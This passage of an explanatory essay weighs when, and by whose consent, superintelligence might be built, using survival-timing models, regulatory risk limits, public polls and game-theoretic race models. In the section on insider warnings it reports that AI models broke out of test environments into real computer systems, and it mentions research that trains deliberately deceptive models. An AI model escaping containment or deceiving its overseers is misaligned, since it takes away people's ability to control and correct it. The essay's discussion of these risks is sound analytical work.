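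In one illustration, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely from today. Jumping ten years ahead along the same path would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would avoid ten years that each carry an extinction risk of slightly over 0.1%. This gain is small compared with the 20% launch risk in the earlier example.

The argument also holds only if safety research speeds up along with everything else. Suppose both AI development and safety research ran twice as fast in the earlier example. Humanity could launch after 23 years instead of 46, at the same 2% risk, and its chance of survival would rise from 94% to 96%. If only AI development sped up and humanity launched after 23 years, the risk at launch would be about 6%, and the chance of survival would fall to 92%.

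The danger of launching a superintelligence also differs in kind from that of living with nuclear weapons, because most of the risk may come from the launch itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that growth has no clear effect on risks of this kind. If each new invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, inventing things faster brings disasters forward without making them more or less likely, and only stopping avoids them. *Existential Risk and Growth*, the 2025 version of their paper, concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may well be high. One can accept that conclusion and still want to hold back one especially dangerous technology while medicine and the rest of science go ahead.

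Their strongest results assume that governments respond to risk in the best possible way, given how much they value the future. A comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* explains that they might not, because countries build dangerous weapons out of fear of being conquered, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear. According to a *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objected that a 2020 draft made consumption the source of the danger, when technology is the more likely source. The 2024 version makes technology dangerous, which answers Thorstad's objection but not the one about rivalry between countries.

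### Can the far future carry this much weight?

If 10²³ future people are at stake, raising the chance of survival by one in a quadrillion would save 100 million lives in expectation. A utilitarian would then have to choose that over saving a million children for certain. Many people take this as proof that something is wrong with the reasoning. In practice, nobody could tell whether an action raised or lowered the chance by so little.

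This objection is serious for anyone who chooses charities by such calculations, but it is weak against waiting to launch superintelligence. In the main example, waiting 46 years raises humanity's chance of survival by 14 percentage points. Waiting would be worthwhile even if humanity had only a thousand years left, because it would give an expected 890 years or so after the launch, compared with 800 for launching now. Waiting is worthwhile only if humanity's future is long compared with the delay, and a few centuries may be enough.

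Thorstad mainly disputes the astronomical numbers. As the *Summary* explains, a high risk in every century also makes later centuries less valuable today, because humanity probably won't reach them. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about a thousand years. Lowering the risk now by one percentage point is then worth a delay of about ten years, not ten million. The benefit becomes astronomical only if the danger later falls almost to zero.

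Binder's model assumes that a successful launch of superintelligence protects humanity from other catastrophes. If it didn't, humanity would face the same background hazard whether or not it launched, so that hazard would be no reason to launch. People might still want superintelligence for its wealth and medicine, but those benefits alone would have to justify the risk of launching.

Other critics doubt that possible people should count at all. A person who is never born doesn't suffer or miss anything, and we have done no one an injustice. The impersonal view can also leave the interests of the living with almost no weight. In Bostrom's supercluster, possible people outnumber the living by more than ten trillion to one, so a tiny improvement in the odds could justify the deaths of everyone alive.

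But ignoring possible people has awkward results too. Bostrom observes that almost any large decision changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. If we ruined the climate of the 23rd century, most of the people living then would never have existed otherwise. A strict person-affecting view gives us no general reason to care how their lives go, a conclusion few people could accept.

Someone who finds both extremes implausible could give some weight to each. One possible compromise is to care equally about humanity's chance of survival and a living person's chance of benefiting. In the main example, with the 0.8% death rate, this makes the best launch time about 19 years from now, when the risk has fallen to about 8%, less than half its starting level.

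## How much risk is acceptable, and who may accept it for everyone?

A decision-maker who has settled whose lives count can use models of the best launch date to work out how much risk to accept. Some people would rather name a limit directly, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson did in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of killing everyone means 160 million deaths on average, about twice as many as in the Second World War.

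Häggström reads Aaronson's 2% figure as the risk above which Aaronson would want AI development halted. Aaronson defines it more narrowly, as the risk he would accept in exchange for knowledge, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or the true quantum theory of gravity. He also hopes AI will help with climate change and other crises, but his definition doesn't count those benefits. Under this definition, the acceptable risk should fall as the questions are answered. Mills reported that an Anthropic mathematician has since used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so accepting a 2% risk now would provide only the answers that safer systems can't find.

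In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson later also used 2% as his estimate of the risk itself. He jokes that he took the geometric mean of the 50% his most worried friends might think sane and the 0.1% his other friends might, which is about 2.2%. His estimate of the risk is almost exactly the risk he would tolerate, so a small change in either would reverse his verdict.

Häggström warns against applying such a limit to one release at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude and Gemini. The chance of surviving n independent releases at 2% each is 0.98ⁿ. Four such releases, as many as TecAdmin listed within ten days in November 2026, would carry a total risk of 7.8%. For 35 releases the total is

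1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%.

To keep the total for all 35 down to 2%, each release would have to stay below about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

The releases may not be independent. If one unknown fact about current training methods decides whether all of these models are deadly or none are, the total risk is 2% however many are released. But each new model is usually more capable than the last, so the risk per release could rise. A limit on each release therefore doesn't limit the total, and someone with a Faust parameter of 2% has accepted only a 2% total risk.

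### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley on atomic bomb design, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at high enough temperatures nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to keep the reaction going, the reaction would spread around the planet.

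Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the meeting, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later wrote that they had agreed never to make the bomb unless the physicists firmly concluded that it could not explode the air or the sea. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance of such an explosion was more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at that limit equaled about 7,000 expected deaths. The limit is thousands of times stricter than Aaronson's. However, Hans Bethe, who checked the calculations, later insisted that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities.

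Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a report for the Los Alamos laboratory. Very hot gas loses energy as radiation, so they compared that loss with the energy from fusion at different temperatures, using pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts. The loss was always larger, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the worst point, and no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, they ended by calling further work "highly desirable".

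Häggström says the first nuclear test, in July 1945, went ahead despite this remaining doubt. The people in charge of the test had earlier calculations but can't have read that sentence, because the report dates from August 1946. The warning was more relevant to the much larger hydrogen bombs of the 1950s. One of those, tested in 1954, exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected six, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. Although that mistake was unrelated to igniting the air, it shows that excellent physicists could get a bomb calculation badly wrong. Odds of three in a million mean little if the chance of an error in the calculation is one in a thousand.

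General Leslie Groves, Oppenheimer and a few officials in Washington decided to test the atomic bomb. The project was secret, so they didn't consult the public, and most members of Congress didn't know about it. The army didn't warn the people living near the test site in New Mexico, where radioactive dust fell afterwards. They couldn't have asked the rest of the world without telling the enemy. AI developers don't have this excuse, since several of their leaders have described the danger in public.

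OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 reminds Häggström of the ignition study. OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that fully characterising the risks would need further research. The ignition study used similar wording but had much stronger evidence, because the physicists could use a well-tested theory to compare energy gains and losses for any bomb, whereas OpenAI had test results for one model. As Häggström points out, no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and people kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release.

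### What regulators allow

For most dangerous technologies, somebody has written down an acceptable risk. These are some of the best-known figures:

| Who sets it | What could happen | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A reactor accident promptly kills a given person living nearby | About 1 in 2 million per year |
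| US Federal Aviation Administration | A particular kind of failure that would destroy an airliner | About 1 in a billion per hour of flight |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | An industrial hazard kills a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year |

If we count the 5% median from Grace and colleagues' survey entirely as death and spread it evenly over 50 years, each person's risk is about one in 1,000 a year. That is ten times the British limit and about 2,000 times the American goal for people living near a reactor.

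Some regulators are even stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. Under a Dutch guideline for hazardous plants, an accident that kills ten people should happen at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills a hundred at most once in ten million years. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be a hundred times rarer. Nobody designed the guideline for eight billion deaths, and extending it that far gives a limit too low to be useful.

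Supporters of AI can fairly object that a power station offers its neighbours much less than superintelligence might offer everyone. Patients accept a 5% risk from surgery when the disease is worse, and Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation treats AI as that kind of operation. Very strict limits can also do harm. Aaronson cites the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, which made reactors so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel instead. He thinks the activists helped to cause the climate crisis while feeling certain that they were saving the world. His example is a good warning about certainty, but it is less helpful when an accident could kill everyone, because a worse climate leaves people alive to change their energy policy.

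The numbers are also hard to transfer because AI has no comparable record of failures. Aircraft engineers estimate a one-in-a-billion risk partly from measured failure rates for individual parts, and nobody could calculate anything similar for a superintelligence. Even the aircraft estimates can be wrong. Boeing assumed that pilots of its 737 MAX would recognise and correct a fault in the flight controls within seconds, but two crashes killed 346 people.

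The burden of proof transfers to AI much better. A company has to satisfy the regulator before it runs a reactor or carries passengers, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that the design is dangerous. Häggström wants AI developers to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. He thinks they have utterly failed to do so.

The British regulator also allows workers to face a risk of up to one in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit for the public. Workers chose the job and get paid for it, whereas other people have the risk imposed on them.

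### Does everyone have to agree?

In medicine, informed consent means that patients understand the risks of a treatment and can refuse it. Häggström would like something similar for AI, but he cites a problem the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson raised in 2006. If everyone affected by a large project has a veto, one person can stop a railway or a dam, and most of the technology that made societies rich would have been blocked. Without a veto, people can't opt out, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call that informed consent.

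Häggström concludes that the medical rule doesn't suit decisions of this size, and asks for democratic consent instead. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand the subject. In *Full speed ahead!*, he also suggests that building superintelligence should require at least the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. That is a much harder test than an election in one country. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so even a perfectly informed vote in the United States would leave the other 96% without a say.

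Majority consent doesn't fully solve Hansson's problem. If 60% of people vote to launch a superintelligence, the other 40% face the same chance of death as if nobody had asked them. Democracies often impose risks on outvoted minorities, for example when they set speed limits. Those minorities usually accept this because the risk is small and they may win the next vote. There would be no next vote after a failed launch, which is a good reason to require more than a bare majority. The result might also depend on the age of the electorate, since in Bostrom's model people with few years left should want an earlier launch.

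Aaronson gives less weight to the demand for permission. He asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars, and by what right anyone would now take language models away from the people who use them. This is a good defence of the chatbots of early 2023, which as far as he knew had not killed anyone, but a weaker one of superintelligence. Early carmakers weren't telling the public that their product might end the human race, and people could see the effects of cars and then pass traffic laws.

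### Nobody agreed to wait, either

A supporter of building advanced AI might reply that delay needs consent too, and that nobody asks the 170,000 people who die every day whether they are willing to die while researchers make AI safer.

Medical consent is asymmetrical. A surgeon needs permission to operate but not to refrain, even if the patient will die without surgery. If the patient refuses, the surgeon can't justify operating by saying that the patient never agreed to the disease.

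A ban on superintelligence, however, uses force to stop people who want to build it and others who want to benefit from it. Governments do something similar when they keep an unapproved drug from a dying patient, and many people think that is wrong. The patient has a strong case because the drug would endanger no one else. Superintelligence is more like a drug that works only if someone puts it in the water supply. Any right the patient has to take that drug doesn't include a right to make everyone else take it.

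So the reply doesn't justify launching without consent. It works better against people who treat delay as harmless, or who demand unanimous agreement and so would wait forever. For a vote to be fair, voters would have to be told about the likely deaths from waiting as well as the risk of launching, and those who chose to wait would share responsibility for the result.

### A prohibition with two conditions

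In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. The early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. By June 2026 the institute listed 134,015 signatories.

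One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes it in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. Whether he is right depends on whether anyone could meet the conditions. Researchers' estimates of the danger run from almost nothing to near certainty, so a broad consensus may be a long way off. The statement also doesn't specify how small the remaining risk must be, and "safely" could mean one chance in fifty to Aaronson and three in a million to Compton.

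The condition about the public resembles Häggström's democratic consent and is just as vague, since it doesn't say which public must approve or what percentage of it. Requiring both conditions makes sense, because a public that approved without good scientific advice wouldn't know what it was approving, and scientists who agreed would still be deciding for everyone else. Legislators have started to take up the idea. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that in September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence.

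Signatures can't show what most people think, so the institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults. According to Fortune (2025), 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that figure counts everyone who didn't support the current development as an opponent, including anyone who was unsure. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the 64% differently, as people who want the work either suspended until it is proven safe or banned outright. Of these, only the people who want to wait for proof might one day give the public support the statement requires.

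### What the public says

Independent polls also find a majority of Americans uneasy about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on an October 2026 poll of American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. In the poll, 64% said the speed of AI development was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

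The answer options offered seem to make little difference to the main result. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) included a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, and 63% still said AI was moving too quickly. Only 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow, so offering "not sure" may mostly attract people who would otherwise seem content. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. It also cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

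Few of these people want to stop AI completely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,051 American adults. Most wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both can happen only if China slows down too, or is far enough behind. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that when 1,001 registered voters had to choose in December 2025, eight in ten preferred developing AI carefully over developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. But they disagreed about who should be in charge, with 28% choosing the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

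Polls like these are poor evidence that people consent to any particular risk. Pollsters asked respondents about the speed of AI development, their worries and regulation, but not what chance of extinction they would accept in return for a cure for cancer. Most respondents answer in seconds, without hearing the arguments, which is one reason some reformers prefer citizens' assemblies. Consent also requires the power to refuse, which answering a poll doesn't give anyone.

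But polls can be good evidence that consent is missing. If most Americans think development is too fast, developers can't plausibly say that the public has tacitly agreed to the current pace. Using a chatbot to check your spelling isn't consent to building superintelligence either. In the Fox News poll, 48% of voters used AI at least monthly, but 63% were extremely or very worried about it.

Opinion outside the United States is more varied. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Nearly 60% of the world's people live in Asia, so developers might win Häggström's global majority more easily than an American one. But excitement about an AI product such as a translation app doesn't show how much risk of extinction people would accept to have it.

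## Why do people build something they think may kill them?

Many of the people building advanced AI think it might kill everyone, themselves included. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), two researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, said that more senior employees are generally more worried.

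That summer, Fortune (2026) reports, both companies had announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. By November some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problem of control could be fixed. More than two dozen people familiar with these debates spoke to Mills, and several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the danger was. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases.

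Critics say the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would shut out smaller competitors. This doesn't fit Coxon very well. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds shares in OpenAI (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Anthropic also listed "existential risks to humanity" in its IPO prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*. That is weaker evidence of sincerity, because companies list even remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

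Someone who believes Hubinger's figure could still build AI for Bostrom's reason, that a good chance of a much longer life is worth a smaller chance of an early death. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Marks instead says that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors will build advanced AI first.

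### "Someone worse would build it"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the second reason in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He thinks that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable. He argues that powerful AI is so simple to create that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. If companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to make them stop. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* quotes him calling this situation a "trap", in which AI is "such a glittering prize" that humanity can hardly restrain it.

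Coxon says people inside Anthropic apply the same reasoning to other companies. They expect no rival to act as responsibly as they would, so they try to build advanced AI first. Anthropic also builds because it believes safety researchers need the most advanced models to work on, according to Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Hubinger, for example, was then trying to train a deliberately deceptive model to find out whether standard methods would remove the deception. Weak models may deceive too clumsily to show how a strong one would behave.

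Sometimes a rival is ready to take a company's place. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models after a dispute over safety limits, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). But OpenAI already had a model to sell. If a leading company stopped training more powerful models, only a few others would have the chips, money and staff to replace it, and they might need longer to get as far.

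The argument can be valid for a single company. Suppose that without it, whoever builds superintelligence first has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful company, whose own system would carry only a 15% risk, joins the race and has a one in three chance of winning. The total risk falls to

1/3 × 15% + 2/3 × 30% = 25%.

But a strong new competitor also makes everyone hurry. If its arrival raises every company's risk by five percentage points, including its own, the total is back to 30%. If the increase is any larger, the company has made the world more dangerous by joining. A company that uses the argument therefore has to know that it is safer than its rivals and how much it speeds them up, and it is badly placed to judge either.

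The argument also fails when every company uses it. If five companies each go ahead because they think they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. Each may be right that the others will build anyway, but the others are building partly because they predict the same thing. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to control the technology. Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. Both are now among the rivals that other developers cite when they say they can't stop.

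The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei commits himself to racing by saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless. Amodei's own essay warns that believing doom to be inevitable is self-fulfilling, and the same could be true of believing that nobody can slow AI down. He also supports restricting exports of AI chips, and if that can hold China back, rivals are less able to go ahead than his argument suggests. At most, the argument shows that one company shouldn't stop alone, and it gives no reason to keep building if the others would stop too.

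### How much safety a race uses up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how competition could lead teams to give up precautions. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

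For example, suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.7, and its rival has a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.4. Their scores are 0.1 and 0.2. The less able team wins, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

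The easiest case to work through is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all n teams have the same safety level, s, and one of them lowers its own by a small amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is an extra chance d of disaster, but the team adds that risk only if it wins, which has a probability of 1/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the benefit equals the cost:

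s × e/µ = 1/n, which means s = µ/(e × n).

(If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.) With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while cutting precautions still raises its chance of winning by the same amount.

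The formulas for µ = 1 give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less hostility always helps. Information does harm because a team takes more risks when it knows it is weak, or when it leads and knows a rival is close. The race is also safer when capability matters more than corner-cutting. Raising µ from 1 to 2 lowers the three figures for two teams with full enmity to 0%, 33% and 42%.

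These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody would expect a real race between two moderately hostile teams to be perfectly safe just because they didn't know who was ahead. The model also treats precautions purely as a disadvantage, although customers will pay for AI that reliably does what they ask. Real companies don't always behave like the teams in the model. Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of possible cybersecurity risks.

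The finding about information is worrying for AI, because companies advertise their test scores with every release and everyone can see how close the race is. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes trust harder to build. A company can hardly promise to stop when its rivals do if it can't find out whether they have stopped.

### When each side would rather stop

Whether two rivals can stop depends partly on how dangerous they think the race is. In a simple model, two countries, A and B, can each build superintelligence or stop. Each values winning safely at 100, both stopping at 60, and a disaster or a rival's victory at 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The table lists both countries' payoffs, A's first, for a 10% and a 50% risk that the winner loses control of its superintelligence.

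| | 10% risk: B stops | 10% risk: B builds | 50% risk: B stops | 50% risk: B builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stops | 60, 60 | 0, 90 | 60, 60 | 0, 50 |
| A builds | 90, 0 | 45, 45 | 50, 0 | 25, 25 |

At a risk of 10%, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get 45 each, when they could have had 60 each by stopping. At 50%, each still prefers to build if the other builds, but would rather stop if the other stops. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will stop if it is sure the other will. The change happens at 40%, where building alone is worth 100 × (1 − 0.4) = 60, the same as stopping together.

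Neither side will hold back unless both think the risk is high. If A thinks the risk is 50% but B thinks it is 10%, B will build, and A will build too because it expects B to.

The usual case for racing is that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts this should see the situation as an assurance game, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. If the advantage would be decisive, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of a system stronger than any army would be catastrophic for the country that built it. Even a system that stayed under control would give a handful of people the means to overthrow their own democracy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan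 more likely to end in war.

In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back, and a country that builds alone gets only 2. These numbers are assumptions. Someone who thinks a country could win quickly and keep control will choose different ones and get a prisoner's dilemma again. Still, the argument is a strong reply to people who want to race because superintelligence would be so powerful, since that power also makes the race dangerous.

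Another of their examples shows why trust matters. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. But if it became convinced that the chance of China building was only 5%, it would do better not to build, even though it still saw a 10% chance of losing control.

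Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that a country might even want to pause alone. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. For evenly matched countries that are fairly sure what superintelligence requires, and where the winner takes everything, the result depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good it would be to win:

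- If the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game.
- Above about 8.9 times, each should pause whatever the other does.

If the winner's advantage is 70% as large, the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one country is ahead, there is also a range in which it wants to pause but the other keeps racing to overtake it.

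The result is less encouraging than it looks. In this model, a country that pauses still has an 18% chance of beating one that races, so "pausing" is closer to slow, careful development than to a real halt. The model also scores a catastrophe relative to losing the race, which counts as zero if the winner takes everything. A government that thinks defeat by a rival is as bad as extinction therefore scores a catastrophe as zero too, which puts it firmly in the prisoner's dilemma. Compton, the physicist who worried about igniting the atmosphere, took the opposite view that it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

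Fear of a rival can keep a race going as much as underestimating AI can. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic sometimes seemed to show "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

### How one optimist can decide for everyone

A dangerous technology can get built even if nobody is racing. In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. That scientist means well, but the others' caution fails to keep the discovery secret. They call this the unilateralist's curse: when many people can each do something harmful, the most optimistic of them may do it.

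Suppose ten companies could each build a system that would in fact do more harm than good. Each studies the question carefully and has only a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it should build. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. So the chance that somebody builds it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

A group of people who are each right 95% of the time gets it wrong 40% of the time, because one mistake is enough.

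"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone give more weight to what the others think. They could discuss the decision and vote on it. If they can't talk, each could reason that their own choice matters only if all the others have decided not to act. A company should then build only if it would still want to after learning that every other company had decided against it.

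Conformity also stops good ideas. Requiring at least six of the ten companies to agree cuts the chance that the harmful system gets built from 40% to about three in a million. But suppose the system would actually be beneficial, and each company has only a 40% chance of recognising this. The chance that it gets built is then 99% if any company may act alone, but only 17% if six must agree. The rule would be terrible for publishing unpopular research, but it is worth adopting when a mistake would be irreversible and a missed opportunity would not, as is the case with superintelligence if humanity can build it later.

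Real AI companies' mistakes aren't independent, because the companies hire one another's staff and read the same papers. If all ten would make the same mistake, the chance of a wrong decision is back to 5%. On the other hand, cautious people rarely start companies to build superintelligence, so the founders are unlikely to be typical judges of the risk. The curse probably explains how such projects begin better than why they continue. Once one company is building, fear of being second is enough to make others join, even if they aren't optimistic about the technology.

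### Systems that nobody can fix alone

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky asks how institutions full of able people can keep doing something plainly bad. One of his main examples is the intravenous feeding of babies who can't absorb food normally. American hospitals used a soybean-oil formula that could cause fatal liver damage, although a fish-oil formula available in Europe seemed much safer.

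Yudkowsky suggests three general explanations. Sometimes the people who could fix a problem gain nothing by fixing it. Sometimes they can't get the information they need, or can't tell whom to trust. And sometimes a system is stuck in a pattern that works badly for everyone, but nobody benefits by being the only one to change. Academic publishing is an example of the third. Researchers send their best papers to expensive journals because publishing there impresses employers, and it impresses employers because the best papers appear there.

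All three apply to AI. A chief executive who slows down may lose investors and staff to a competitor. The companies hold evidence that regulators need, and even METR could publish little of what it learned at Anthropic. A researcher who resigns gives up a large salary, and the company can hire someone else. Coxon urged his former colleagues not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to keep their heads down, but if only one more of them leaves, development will probably continue.

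This kind of explanation is easy to take too far. Almost any bad outcome looks inevitable once someone has described everybody's incentives, and Yudkowsky himself warns readers not to assume too quickly that a whole field is incompetent. There are also only a few leading AI companies, compared with thousands of hospitals and journals, so Parfit's point about small groups applies, and the companies have less excuse for saying they are trapped.

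### Money, status and curiosity

People may also build AI for money. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was aiming for a stock-market valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI for more than $1 trillion. Money can motivate people even though nobody could spend it after everyone is dead, because one person's decision changes the risk very little.

A selfish person can fully believe that advanced AI is dangerous and still take the money to build it. Suppose a researcher's resignation would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so the improvement in the researcher's own chance of survival is worth $10. A chief executive who could lower the risk by a whole percentage point would get a personal benefit worth $100,000, still far less than a founder's shares. The choice seems strange only if these people care about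 others, because the researcher would save 8,000 lives on average and the chief executive 80 million.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. The pledge is good evidence that wealth isn't their only motive, although the remaining fifth would probably still be billions of dollars. It doesn't rule out a wish for influence or fame, since the person who builds the first superintelligence safely could expect to be one of the most famous people in history.

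Some scientists have admitted that curiosity drives them. Oppenheimer said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. In 2015, Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton why he kept working on AI despite expecting governments to misuse it. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and later signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

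Curiosity explains why people enter the field much better than it explains why they hurry. Someone who only wanted to understand intelligence could spend decades studying the models that already exist. Money, status and fear of rivals give people reasons to be first. They also make people more receptive to the argument that someone worse would otherwise build advanced AI, since motivated reasoning is easiest when the convenient conclusion is also respectable.

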